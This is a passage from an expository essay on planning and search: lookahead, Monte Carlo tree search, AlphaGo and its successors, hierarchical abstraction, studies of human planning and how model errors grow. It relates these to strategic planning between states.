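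Their formal example has one unknown, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A noisy test costs 1 and gives the right answer slightly more than half the time. A perfect test also costs 1, but the planner can use it only after building a chain of instruments, each of which requires the one before. The planners they consider look d steps ahead and rate each action by the information it can yield within those steps. Because the chain has d + 1 links, starting it yields no information within d steps, and these planners rate the first instrument as a cost with no benefit. The noisy test yields a little information, so the planners choose it every time.

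Suppose that the cheap test is right 51 per cent of the time, the planner looks three steps ahead, and each of the four instruments costs 3. The chain and the perfect test cost 13 in total, while reaching 99 per cent confidence with the cheap test takes about 5,600 tries on average. As the cheap test gets weaker, the ratio of the planner's cost to the necessary cost grows without limit. The theorem is that, for every fixed lookahead, there is some problem on which these planners incur arbitrarily many times the necessary cost. A planner that looked two steps further would solve this problem, but it would fail in the same way if the chain were two links longer.

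The result is narrower than it may sound. Hassoon and Dredze exclude planners that give a separate value to what lies beyond the horizon, and a good evaluation function does exactly that. Their own remedy is an estimate of the remaining cost to the goal, made up of two terms:

h = h_cap + h_exp

The first term is the cost of the least expensive set of instruments that the goal still requires. The second is the amount of evidence still missing, divided by the highest rate at which any test can supply it. The planner can compute both terms without searching through the intermediate steps. It also estimates the cost of reaching the goal directly and takes the route with the lower estimated cost.

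They tested this on simulated logic circuits, with two instruments costing 3 each and a budget of 30. The planner with the estimate reached its goal in all 100 circuits, at an average cost of 9.2. A planner that maximised immediate information built nothing and failed in all 100. Planners with a fixed lookahead succeeded only when the lookahead was longer than the chain.

With h_cap removed from the estimate, the planner never built anything. With h_exp removed, it built both instruments and then wasted its budget on useless tests. When it skipped the comparison with the direct route, it built instruments even when the cheap test was good enough, at more than twice the necessary cost.

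The test favoured the estimate because the planner knew in advance which instrument unlocked which test. Hassoon and Dredze built the circuits to demonstrate the mechanism and do not claim that such long chains are common in real science. A shipyard or an intelligence service is also useful only for what it later makes possible, but a government has no reliable list of what that will be.

### Monte Carlo tree search

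In Go, neither alpha-beta nor hand-written evaluation functions worked well. There are about 250 moves to consider, and the value of a stone may depend on a fight a hundred moves later. The method that made progress, in 2006, was *Monte Carlo tree search*, which estimates the value of a move by playing out many games from it. Justesen, Mahlmann and colleagues (2018), in *Playing Multiaction Adversarial Games*, set out its four phases, which the program repeats until its time runs out:

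1. Selection: starting from the current position, follow the most promising moves through the tree built so far, until reaching a position with an untried move.
2. Expansion: add the position after that move to the tree.
3. Simulation: play on from there to the end of the game by a quick rule, which may simply choose moves at random.
4. Backpropagation: add the result to the record of every position along the path.

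Most of the skill is in selection. The usual rule chooses the move with the highest value of

X + C × √(2 ln n / m)

Here X is the move's average result so far, m is the number of times the program has tried it, n is the number of visits to the current position, and C sets the weight given to exploration. Suppose the program has visited a position 100 times. It has tried one move 70 times, with an average of 0.6, and a second move 30 times, with an average of 0.5. With C = 1/√2, the first move scores 0.86 and the second 0.89, so the program tries the second again, although it has done worse so far. As trials accumulate, the exploration term shrinks and the choice depends mostly on the averages.

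The tree therefore grows deep where the results are good and stays shallow elsewhere. Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, recalls how strange this seemed to researchers who had learned that a program must try every move, because one that looks harmless may hide an attack. Monte Carlo tree search skips some moves by design, yet it played Go much better than minimax. Programs using it reached a strong amateur level and stayed there for years.

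It can also solve the instrument-building problem. Hassoon and Dredze gave a version of it the same circuits and the same list of what unlocks what. With two instruments it needed 300 simulated runs per decision to succeed reliably, and with five it needed 3,000. Their estimate needed 11 to 19 evaluations per decision at every chain length they tried. Sampling can replace foresight about distant benefits, but it needs more runs as the chain gets longer.

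### AlphaGo and its successors

AlphaGo, a program by the AI company DeepMind, added learned judgement to this search. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. According to Plaat, experts had expected such a win to take at least another ten years.

*Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes two kinds of network used by the Go program AlphaGo. A *policy network* looks at a position and gives each legal move a probability. This reduces the breadth of the search, because the program spends its time on the few moves that a strong player might consider. The network first learned from 30 million positions in games between strong human players. A *value network* estimates who will win from a position. This reduces the depth of the search, because the program can judge a position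 without following it to the end of the game. The value network learned from games that the program had played against itself. AlphaGo averaged this network's estimate with the result of one quick simulated game.

The selection rule now gives each move the score

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + m)

Q is the average value found so far after the move, P is the policy network's probability for the move, N is the number of visits to the position, m is the number of times the program has tried the move, and c is a constant. Under the older rule, an untried move scores infinitely high, so the program has to try all 250 moves in a position before it concentrates on any. Under the new rule, with c = 1, an untried move with P = 0.4 gets a bonus of 4 after 100 visits, while one with P = 0.001 gets 0.01. If the better moves average 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1, and an untried move starts with Q = 0, the program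 first tries the move with P = 0.001 after about 250,000 visits.

This prunes the search without a proof. The program saves nearly all the work of searching the unlikely move if the network has judged it correctly, but may never detect the error if the network is wrong.

Tests of the separate parts show how much each contributes. Silver, Huang and colleagues played the policy network, without search, against Pachi, a strong program that ran 100,000 simulations per move without such networks. The policy network won 85 per cent of the games. The effect of adding search can be measured in a later version, AlphaGo Zero, which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) rated with and without search in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. They used the Elo scale, on which a lead of 400 points means an expected score of about ten to one.

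| Program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |
| The 2015 version of AlphaGo, with search | 3,144 |
| The version that beat Lee Sedol, with search | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |

The network alone nearly matched the complete program of two years earlier, and its judgement made search feasible. Adding search corrected many of the network's errors and raised the rating by 2,130 points. By the Elo formula, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program.

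AlphaGo Zero also learned from its own search. It started with random play, given only the rules. During training it ran 1,600 simulations for each move and adjusted its network to predict both the moves the search had preferred and the winner of the game. The improved network made the next searches better, which gave the network better examples to learn from. In the terms used earlier, the program repeatedly turned the results of direct optimisation into an amortised rule. The strongest version played 29 million games against itself.

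AlphaZero also applied the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). In the chess match that Silver, Hubert and colleagues reported in 2018, it won 155 of 1,000 games against the leading program Stockfish, lost 6 and drew the rest. It examined about 60,000 positions per second, a thousandth as many as Stockfish. MuZero, which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues described in 2020, learned a model of the game from experience and used that in its search instead of the rules, although the games it learned from still followed the exact rules.

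Learned judgement can fail badly in positions unlike those in which it developed. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent to find weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program built on AlphaGo's methods. This opponent won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, mostly by surrounding stones in an unusual circular pattern that KataGo misjudged. Expert human players could use the same tactic. An opponent in a war also has strong reason to look for situations that the other side misjudges.

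### Chess without search

A network can play strong chess without searching a tree of moves. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used Stockfish to rate the moves in positions from 10 million human games, which gave about 15 billion examples. They then trained a network to predict these ratings. The network rates every legal move and plays the one with the highest rating, without considering any reply. In fast online games against people, it reached an Elo rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level on the site where it played.

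This is nearly pure amortised optimisation, and it shows that experience can replace nearly all search at the moment of play, at least well enough to beat almost every human. But that experience itself came from search. Stockfish had searched billions of times to produce the ratings, and the network remained weaker than Stockfish. Training a strategist this way would first require a source of correct answers to billions of strategic questions.

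### Hidden information

Until recently, as Schmid explains, researchers could combine search with evaluation functions only in games where both players see everything. Rock-paper-scissors illustrates the difficulty. Suppose one player chooses in secret and evaluates each option by assuming the opponent will then play well, which means choosing at random. Rock, paper and scissors are all worth 0 on average, so a search that relied on these values would rate playing rock every time as highly as any other strategy. An opponent who noticed would play paper and always win. Evaluating a single position is not enough because the value of having played rock depends on how often the player would have played paper or scissors.

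Schmid and his colleagues' solution in poker was DeepStack, a program that assigns a probability to every hand each player might hold. Its networks estimate the values of all those hands together. DeepStack was the first program to beat professional players at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em.

Stratego is a much larger problem. Each player sets up 40 pieces whose identities are hidden from the opponent, and the game tree has about 10^535 nodes. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepNash, a program that uses no search. DeepNash learned a policy by playing against itself and reached the top three among expert human players on a popular online site.

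*Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) has since used search again, combining self-play with a search during the game. It reports results far above the level of the best human players, for a training cost of a few thousand dollars. Hidden information alone is therefore no longer a good reason to think a strategic problem is beyond such programs.

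In two-player poker and Stratego, one side's gain is still the other's loss. Schmid points out that such games have a policy that cannot lose on average against any opponent, if the player takes each side equally often. This guarantee disappears with three or more players, and it is no longer clear what a program should try to compute.

### When one turn combines many moves

In most war games a player moves many units before the opponent replies, so the options multiply within a single turn. Justesen and colleagues tested how this affects tree search in Hero Academy, a tactical game in which a player takes five actions per turn. With about 60 options for each action, a turn has 60^5, or roughly 778 million, possible sequences. The tests left out the game's randomness and hidden cards, so the only added difficulty was the number of combinations.

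Each program had six seconds per turn. Plain Monte Carlo tree search completed about 258,000 iterations, but its deepest line averaged only 6.4 actions, so the search barely reached the opponent's first reply. It did no better than a program that took the best-looking action five times in a row.

Justesen and colleagues then tried several ways to narrow the search. One version of tree search dropped the exploration term, so after trying each option once it followed only the best. Another, "bridge burning", divided the search time into five parts and permanently fixed one action at the end of each. A third method, which did not use a tree, started with 100 random five-action plans, scored the position at the end of each, kept the better half, and made new plans by combining and slightly altering those it kept. All of them used the same hand-written measure of each side's unit strength.

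| Method | Win rate against plain tree search |
|---|---|
| Best single action, five times | 51.5% |
| Search through the sequences of one turn in order | 88% |
| Bridge burning | 95.5% |
| Evolving whole plans | 98% |
| Tree search without exploration | 100% |

Evolving whole plans worked better than the table suggests. It won about 80 per cent of its games against the method that went through sequences in order, even though it examined only 9,300 different outcomes per turn and its opponent examined some 580,000. Going through sequences in order mostly varies the last few actions, while evolution can change any part of the plan. Evolution's advantage over tree search grew when the experimenters allowed ten or more actions per turn.

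The program was good at working out a single turn, but it never looked beyond that turn, so it also ignored the opponent completely. That may explain its results in games against people, which restored the chance and hidden cards. Self-described beginners won 13 of the 26 games they finished against it, and self-described experts won all 16 of theirs.

TripleA, a computer version of the board game *Axis & Allies*, is closer to strategy between states. Players move armies between territories on a map, and dice decide the battles. In *MCTS-based Planning for Grand Strategy Games*, Roxo adapted the methods from Hero Academy to TripleA and had to prune very heavily to make them work. His programs considered one territory at a time, discarded every attack that looked likely to fail, and replaced the dice with the most likely result. When not attacking, they moved the units in a territory as two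 halves.

With one second per move, both forms of tree search won about 72 per cent of their games against TripleA's strongest built-in computer player, counting draws as half a win. The evolutionary method won 60.5 per cent. It may have lost its advantage because planning by territory made each turn a shorter sequence with more options at each step.

The test was much simpler than the full game. Two players with 28 units each fought over 14 territories, with no purchases, aircraft or landings from the sea. Roxo accepts that this may have handicapped the built-in player, which was designed for a game that includes them. The results also don't measure what is lost by pruning. An attack that is likely to fail may still be worth making if it draws defenders away from somewhere else, but his programs could never discover this because they pruned such attacks. According to Roxo, the developers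 of a commercial game, *Total War: Attila*, used similar pruning and still found it impractical to search more than one turn ahead.

### What learned judgement needed, and what strategy lacks

AlphaGo Zero could improve through self-play because every game followed exact rules, was very easy to repeat and had an indisputable winner. The chess network that played without search depended on the same conditions indirectly, through Stockfish. Hero Academy and TripleA also had exact rules and clear results, but their programs relied on hand-written judgement, and learning over millions of games might have improved them considerably.

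Strategy between states only partly meets these conditions. Planners know some of the rules, such as how far a ship can sail or how much fuel an army uses, but they have no comparable rule for how an ally's parliament will react to heavy losses. MuZero showed that a program can learn a model instead of being given one, so a program could plan without written rules if it had plenty of experience to learn from.

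Wars provide very little experience to learn from. Correlates of War, a standard dataset, lists fewer than a hundred wars between states from 1816 to 2007, and most of them involved weapons and governments that no longer exist. AlphaGo Zero, by contrast, played 29 million games under identical rules. Historians also can't replay a war with one decision changed to see whether that decision mattered.

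The results are unclear as well. A government may win a war and regret it twenty years later, and its own citizens may disagree about whether it won. A learning program needs a number at the end of each game, and somebody would have to decide what that number measures. Finally, there are usually more than two powers, with partly shared interests, which removes both the proofs behind alpha-beta and the guarantee available in poker and Stratego. (Programs for Diplomacy, a seven-player game of negotiation, have made some progress there.)

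The shortage of replays is the hardest of these gaps to close. A simulator can supply any number of replays and a score, but its designers must first decide how governments and populations behave. A program trained in it will learn to exploit those assumptions, whether or not they are correct.

Smaller military problems, where physics supplies most of the rules, are more promising. In August 2020, in trials run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, a program trained in simulation beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five simulated dogfights. The simulator gave the program its opponent's exact position at every moment.

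## Planning at a higher level of abstraction

Abstraction makes the steps of a plan larger, so that the plan needs fewer of them, and fills in their details later. For example, someone travelling from Leeds to Naples decides to fly before looking up the bus to the airport. Pruning instead keeps the steps as they are and skips some of the branches.

### What subgoals save

Twelve steps with ten options each give 10^12 possible sequences. Suppose the planner already knows three states that a good plan passes through, after the third, sixth and ninth steps. These states divide the plan into four stretches with 10^3 sequences each. If the planner can solve each stretch separately, it has only 4 × 1,000 = 4,000 sequences to examine. Richard Korf described such savings in general terms in a 1987 analysis of planning as search.

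A planner that doesn't know the intermediate states has to find them, usually by solving a simplified version of the problem. Montgomery and Durfee (1993), in *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Distributed Problem Solving*, give the arithmetic for this case. Take a plan of 16 steps with ten options at each. The planner first looks for a plan of four large steps, then works out each large step as four small ones. If there are also ten options for each large step, that makes five problems of 10^4 sequences, or 50,000 in place of 10^16. More levels save more. With four levels, each splitting a step into two, there are 15 problems of 100 sequences, or 1,500 in total. For a plan of n steps, in which each larger step contains k smaller ones, the total is

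(n − 1)/(k − 1) × b^k

If k stays fixed, this grows only in proportion to the length of the plan.

Once one planner has solved the top-level problem, others can work on its parts at the same time. In the four-level example, this cuts the elapsed time to that of solving four problems in a row, or 400 sequences. Dividing planners into teams also reduces the communication needed for coordination. Montgomery and Durfee had simulated delivery robots avoid collisions by negotiating only within their own team, while team leaders negotiated with each other. Sixty-four robots form 2,016 pairs, but in teams of four, with the leaders themselves in teams of four, only 126 pairs need to negotiate. Armies and ministries are organised in the same way, partly for this reason.

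All these savings depend on strong conditions. The subgoals must be known or easy to find, the planner must be able to reach them in order, and later steps must not undo them. Knoblock (1991), in *Search reduction in hierarchical problem solving*, set out assumptions sufficient to reduce the growth of the search from exponential to linear. Two of these are that the planner never has to revise an upper-level decision and that the pieces are of equal size. Size matters because the largest piece accounts for most of the search. Twelve steps split into one stretch of nine and three single steps still require about a billion sequences.

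The pieces must also be independent. Bacchus and Yang, in *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*, point out that a planner has to solve interacting pieces together. If two of the four three-step stretches interact, the total rises from 4,000 to 1,002,000. If all four interact, it is back to 10^12. The Tower of Hanoi meets all of Knoblock's assumptions, and Montgomery and Durfee's program solved it in the time the formula predicts. The delivery-robot problem violated some of them, but abstraction still helped. When the experimenters relaxed the assumptions further, abstraction only added overhead.

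### Macro-actions, options and task networks

A player who has put some pieces of a Rubik's Cube in place generally has to move them again to place the rest. Korf (1985), in *Macro-Operators*, calls subgoals *serialisable* if a planner can achieve them in some order without ever violating one it has already achieved. The obvious subgoals for the cube, one per piece, are not serialisable.

Korf also looked for an evaluation function. He computed the distance to the solution from each of the 3,674,160 states of the 2 × 2 × 2 cube, an average of 8.76 moves, and compared these distances with four plausible measures of progress, such as the number of pieces in the right place. None of the measures identified a group of states even one move closer to the solution than average, so none was as useful a guide to progress as a count of pieces is in chess.

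People solve the cube anyway, with memorised sequences of turns. A *macro-action* is a sequence of ordinary actions that the planner treats as one. Each of Korf's macros puts one more piece where it belongs, and any pieces it disturbs along the way are back in place by the end. His program keeps a table with a column for each piece and applies one macro from each column. If one corner of the small cube stays fixed, the next can be in any of 21 combinations of place and orientation, and the ones after it in 18, 15, 12, 9 and 6, which leaves the last corner correct automatically. The table has only 81 entries, the sum of these numbers, whereas the number of states is their product.

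Finding the whole table took about as long as solving a single scrambled cube without it, so the macros made up for their search time almost immediately. However, they produce longer solutions. In the worst case, a solution is as long as the shortest one multiplied by the number of subgoals.

Fixed sequences of actions suit a puzzle in which every move has a predictable result. In 1999, Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh introduced a more flexible unit for uncertain worlds, the *option*. An option consists of a set of states in which it can start, a rule for choosing actions while it runs, and a condition for stopping. For example, "withdraw to the river" is an option for a brigade when the road behind it is open. The commander reacts to events on the way and stops at the river. To search over options, a planner needs to predict where each one will end, how long it will take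 and what losses it will bring, but it can ignore the individual actions within it. A planner that considers only options may miss the best plan if no combination of them can produce it. Including ordinary actions in the search avoids this problem but gives up some of the saving in computation.

A *hierarchical task network* stores methods for breaking tasks into smaller ones. For example, a staff might be able to move a brigade to a port by road or by rail, with the rail move broken into assembling trains, loading, travelling and unloading, in that order. The planner chooses a method for each task, then for each resulting task, until only ordinary actions remain. It never tries loading the trains before assembling them, but it also never finds a plan that its methods don't cover, such as sending the brigade by canal.

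He and colleagues measured how much macro-actions help a planner with a partial view of the state. Their simulated robot explores an 8 × 8 grid with five rocks, some valuable and some worthless. It can tell which are which only by visiting beacons, which are in different places from the rocks. The 11 macro-actions each sent the robot to a particular rock, a particular beacon or the exit. Without them, SARSOP, a leading planner that plans in advance, scored 8.46 on average after 25,000 seconds of computation. With them, it scored 18.78 after 1,000 seconds. A robot that knew the value of every rock from the start would have scored 21.37.

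Without macros, the planner never identified a detour to a beacon as worthwhile, because the benefit came too many steps later. This is the same problem as in instrument-building, and here people solved it by specifying which places were worth visiting. On a larger grid with six rocks, the same planner improved only from 9.43 to 11.42, out of a possible 30.95, before it ran out of memory.

Macros also don't reduce the number of possible observation sequences. The robot has five ordinary actions, which give 5^12, or about 244 million, action sequences over twelve steps. With 11 macros of four steps each, there are only 11^3 = 1,331. But the robot also receives a yes-or-no reading for each of five rocks at every step, so there are still 32^12, or about 10^18, possible observation sequences. That is too many to enumerate, so He and colleagues had to sample them or summarise them mathematically.

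### Abstractions from a language model

The robot's macros came from experts who knew the problem. Researchers have since tried to get part of this knowledge from language models. *Think Small, Plan Smart* (Tang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that takes a task in ordinary English, such as stacking blocks in a certain order. A language model translates the objects, starting state and goal into a formal notation. A conventional program then searches for a plan, and another program checks that each action is possible at its point in the plan.

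The search is also smaller than usual. In a world of twenty objects, an action that involves three objects has 20^3 = 8,000 versions. The planner runs many searches in parallel, gives each at most half of these versions, and combines the parts that work. Across four robot-planning domains, the system raised the success rate by an average of 21.47 per cent over the best earlier systems and used 13 per cent less text from the language model.

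People still supplied the hardest part. Tang and colleagues gave the system the rules of each domain in advance, including the actions, their preconditions and their effects. The language model decided which facts of a particular task to express in that vocabulary, but not which kinds of fact matter. A government planning over "fronts" and "alliances" has to decide that itself.

### How abstraction fails

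Whether a detail matters depends on the problem. Knoblock (1994), in *Automatically Generating Abstractions for Planning*, gives the example of a robot that moves boxes between rooms. The robot can usually ignore the doors while planning, because it can open them as it goes. But if the task is to close a particular door, the robot may have to plan a route to it. Knoblock's program ALPINE therefore builds a new set of abstraction levels for each problem. It guarantees that filling in the details will not undo what the more abstract plan achieved, but it does not guarantee that the details can be filled in.

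A small military example with invented numbers illustrates both dangers. A government wants to send an army corps to an ally under attack, and the shortest route crosses a neutral country. The government's upper-level plan is to obtain transit rights, move the corps by rail and reinforce the front.

Suppose the upper level has a single state called "transit agreed", with a 70 per cent chance that the agreement covers armed troops and a 30 per cent chance that it covers only supplies. Rail is worth 10 if troops may cross and 0 if they may not. Going by sea is slower and worth 6 either way. A planner who treats the two agreements as the same state compares an expected value of 0.7 × 10 = 7 for rail with 6 for the sea, and always chooses rail. A planner who distinguishes them uses rail when troops may cross and the sea when they may not, for an expected value of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.8. Merging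 the two agreements into one state therefore lowers the expected value by 1.8, and searching further ahead with the same merged state would not recover the loss.

Now suppose the neutral country does admit troops. The corps needs 140 trains and the line carries 12 a day, so the move takes nearly twelve days, but the ally can hold out for only eight. Each step of the upper-level plan looked possible, yet no timetable gets the corps there in time. The ally's ammunition also arrives on this line, so every troop train delays a supply train, and the planner can't treat moving the corps and supplying the front as separate problems.

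Bacchus and Yang say that a set of levels has the *downward refinement property* if every upper-level plan has a workable version below whenever the problem has a solution. They found this property uncommon in practice, and in experiments with two planning programs, abstraction sometimes made the search slower. To see why, they assumed that each plan has B possible versions at the next level down, and that each version works with probability p. If p is 1, the planner never has to backtrack. If p is below 1 but above 1/B, the work grows by a factor of the order of (pB)^(n−1), where n is the number of levels. With ten versions of each plan, an even chance that each works, and four levels, this is 5^3 = 125.

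The worst case is when some plans work but many don't, because the planner can spend a long time elaborating a plan that fails only at the most detailed levels. If hardly any plans work, the planner usually detects the failures early and moves on, and if nearly all of them work, it has few failures to deal with. For the same reason, Bacchus and Yang found that it is usually better to settle the doubtful details first and leave the safe ones until last, so the government in the example should have consulted its railway staff before it sent an ambassador.

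Even railway staff may disagree about whether a deployment is feasible. On 1 August 1914 Kaiser Wilhelm II, who briefly believed that Britain would keep France out of the war, wanted to send the German army east against Russia alone. His chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, replied that nobody could improvise the deployment of a million men. After the war, a general who had run the military railways published a book to show that the railways could have moved much of the army in time.

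### Where a model of the larger units comes from

L Rudolf L describes two ways to build a model of alliances, fronts and economies, either from patterns in history or by deriving it from smaller units. Each brings back a difficulty that abstraction was supposed to remove.

A planner needs many similar cases to find a reliable pattern. There have been fewer than a hundred wars between states since 1816. Sorting them by five yes-or-no features, such as whether the attacker had an ally and whether the two sides shared a border, would give 32 categories with an average of about three wars in each. Estimating how often the attacker wins to within ten percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence, would require nearly a hundred independent cases in a single category. With three cases, the margin of error is more than fifty points.

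Broader categories contain more cases, but they mix situations that require different actions. If the planner drops all five features, there are almost enough wars for the estimate, but Prussia's war with Austria in 1866 is then in the same category as the Falklands War. This is the "transit agreed" mistake on a larger scale. The planner has to trade the error from having too few cases against the error from mixing different situations, and with so few wars neither can be small. History is a better guide to events that happen often. There have been thousands of elections, strikes and harvest failures, and a planner can learn something about an economy or a coalition from them.

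Deriving the results of upper-level actions from lower-level moves does not require an earlier war of the same kind, but it does require searching the lower level. Suppose the upper-level model has 20 states and ten actions, and the planner wants to know what follows each of the 200 combinations. If each answer depends on three rounds of moves among five powers with ten options each, there are (10^5)^3 = 10^15 possible sequences for each combination. Sampling reduces the work, but it cannot correct a wrong assumption about how the powers choose, and such errors can grow with each simulated round.

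Korf's program also derived its upper level from a lower one, and it succeeded because the rules of the cube are exact and the same table works for every scrambled cube. A strategist is uncertain of the rules and may use such a table for only one war.

Planners can mix the two methods. A staff officer can use a railway line's signals, gradients and sidings to calculate how many trains it can carry, and use precedent to predict political decisions. The upper-level model is then least reliable where it describes political decisions, and a strategy that depends on an ally's endurance relies on that part of the model.

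### How people plan

Psychologists have long disagreed about whether skilled planners look further ahead or mainly recognise more patterns. In de Groot's studies, chess players at every level seemed to search in much the same way. But chess is so complicated that it is hard to measure how deeply a player has searched, and many laboratory tasks are too simple to require planning far ahead.

van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, chose a game in between. Two players take turns placing pieces on a board of four rows and nine columns, and the first to get four in a row wins. The rules take a minute to learn, yet the board has about 1.2 × 10^16 positions in which the game is still going on, according to *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions*, a study of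 patients with brain damage that uses the same game. The researchers fitted a model of tree search to people's moves and estimated how deep each player's search went. Stronger players searched deeper, both in the laboratory and in data from a mobile version of the game. Wei Ji Ma, one of the researchers, told Medical Xpress (2023) that even a fairly modest amount of practice can increase the depth.

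These search depths are still small. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) represented an expert with a similar model that looks about five moves ahead. A full search to that depth from an empty board would cover 36 × 35 × 34 × 33 × 32 sequences, or about 45 million, so a person who looks that far ahead must skip nearly all of them. People probably learn to search deeper and to judge better what to skip at the same time, which would explain why the old dispute has been hard to settle.

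Collins and colleagues were mainly interested in beginners. They wrote 121 board games, almost all of them new to the participants, and asked 238 people to judge how fair each game was before playing it. A model that looks one move ahead, and simulates about six quick games played that way, accounted for 81 per cent of the variation in the average judgements, which is as much as any model could be expected to explain given the noise in the answers. The five-move model accounted for 65 per cent and random play for 47 per cent.

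These people did fairly well with shallow search. In the 78 games for which the researchers could work out the correct answers, people's judgements accounted for 62 per cent of the variation in those answers. The one-move model also examined about 500 times fewer positions than the five-move model. However, all the games involved placing pieces on a grid, so even the beginners had a good idea of what progress looked like.

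People can look further ahead when a problem requires it. The participants in *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* traced a path through a grid on their phones, collecting gems without visiting any point twice. Always heading for the nearest gem worked in some problems but led to a dead end in others, where the player had to plan up to eight gems ahead. Participants tended to plan about as far ahead as each problem demanded.

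People also simplify a problem before they search. In *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (2021), Ho and colleagues had people navigate mazes, then tested which obstacles they remembered. Their theory is that people keep an obstacle in mind if including it improves the plan enough to justify the extra effort. It predicts that people will remember an obstacle that affects their choice of route, even if it is far from the path they take, and forget an irrelevant one. The theory improved predictions more than any of ten alternatives, including how visible an obstacle was.

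People might have remembered those obstacles simply because they had looked at them or moved past them. To check, the researchers showed the same patterns to 88 new participants who had nothing to plan, and had another 80 follow a trail that an earlier participant had taken. The theory still helped explain what the original planners remembered after allowing for the effects of looking and moving, so planning itself had shaped their mental picture of the maze.

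The theory is better at describing which simplification people arrive at than at explaining how they find it. Working out which obstacles are relevant seems to require some of the planning that the simplification is meant to save. A person looking at a maze can see all of it and make a good guess at a glance, but a foreign ministry deciding whether to leave a neighbour's railways out of its plans can't see its whole situation that way. As Ma said of his own results, researchers still have to connect planning in the laboratory with planning in real life.

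## How errors grow with the length and breadth of the search

Backward induction finds the plan that is best according to the model, so even a complete search can return the wrong plan if the model is wrong. For example, a cook who overestimates how many eggs are rotten could choose the saucer when the bowl was better. A faster computer doesn't correct the model, and a longer or wider search can make the result worse.

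### Small errors in a long plan

If a planner predicts each step correctly with probability 0.9, and the errors are independent, the chance of getting ten steps right is 0.9^10, or 35 per cent. To have a 90 per cent chance of getting all ten right, the planner must be right about 99 per cent of the time at each step. Real errors often share a cause. A planner who misunderstands an allied government, for example, may mispredict everything that government does. If the ten predictions succeed or fail together, the chance of getting them all right is higher than 35 per cent, but any failure affects every step.

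A wrong prediction is harmful only if it changes what the plan is worth. A standard result, the *simulation lemma*, limits that damage. Take a plan of H steps with a known payoff between 0 and 1 at each. For every state and action, let the model's probability for any event at the next step be within ε of the true one. Now imagine the real world and the model running side by side. They come apart with probability at most ε at each step, so the chance that they have separated after t steps is at most tε, and the expected payoff at the next step is wrong by at most the same amount. Adding this up over the whole plan gives

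error in the plan's value ≤ ε × (0 + 1 + … + (H − 1)) = ε × H(H − 1)/2

With ε = 0.01, the error is at most 0.45 over ten steps, out of a possible 10 points. Over a hundred steps it can reach 49.5 out of 100. The loss from choosing the wrong plan can be twice as large, because the model may overrate the chosen plan and underrate the best one. These figures are for the worst case, in which every error changes the score as much as possible and the predicted path never rejoins the true one.

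### When a shorter horizon gives a better plan

A planner with a poor model can therefore do better by looking less far ahead, even when computation is free. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, analysed a planner that estimates its model from n observed results of each action in each state. Payoffs in the real problem have a discount factor γ*, but the planner may use a lower one, γ. A discount factor of 0.99 corresponds to a horizon of about a hundred steps, and 0.9 to about ten. With probability at least 1 − δ, the planner loses no more than

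(γ* − γ)/((1 − γ*)(1 − γ)) × R + 2R/(1 − γ)² × √(ln(2SAP/δ)/(2n))

where R is the largest payoff per step, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and P is the number of plans that could be best under some set of transition probabilities. The first term is the cost of neglecting later payoffs, which disappears as γ approaches γ*. The second is the cost of an inaccurate model. It shrinks with more data but grows with the horizon, and going from ten steps to a hundred multiplies the factor in front of the root by 100. The total is generally smallest at some horizon in between, which gets longer as the data improve.

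Nobody could use this formula to calculate the best horizon. With ten states, two actions, ten observations of each action in each state, γ = 0.9 and 95 per cent confidence, the second term alone exceeds the largest total payoff possible when γ* = 0.99. The experiments, on small, randomly generated problems, are better evidence. Raising γ always made the plan look better in the estimated model. In the true problem, it improved the plan at first and then made it worse, and the turning point came at a higher γ when the planner had more data.

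Jiang and colleagues explain this as overfitting. A planner that considers only the immediate payoff has the same best plan under every model, barring ties. As the planner looks further ahead, more plans could be best under some model. With ten states and two actions, the number eventually reaches at least 256 of the 1,024 possible plans. A planner with that many candidates and little data can easily choose one that fits chance patterns in the data.

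Learned simulators show a similar pattern. *HaM-World* (2026) describes a planner for simulated control tasks that plans six steps ahead and replans after every real observation. When the researchers changed only this horizon, the best setting was between 6 and 14 steps on all four tasks. At 20 steps, performance on three of the tasks was 8.8 to 85.8 per cent worse than at six. Model error may not be the only cause, because the planner tried the same number of action sequences at every horizon and so searched less thoroughly at longer horizons.

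The horizon can vary between states. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) sets it according to how much error the model accumulates around each state. By the same reasoning, a general staff could plan its railway movements weeks ahead but predict its allies' decisions only days ahead. A short horizon still has the drawback described earlier, since the planner won't build anything whose benefits come only after the horizon.

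### Why the winner disappoints

Comparing more plans creates a different problem. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that decision-makers who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased. An option is more likely to be chosen if its estimate happens to be too high, so the chosen option's estimate is too high on average.

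The size of the effect is easy to calculate when all the options are equally good and the errors in their estimates are independent and normally distributed with the same standard deviation. The last column is in units of that standard deviation.

| Number of options | Average overestimate of the winner |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 |

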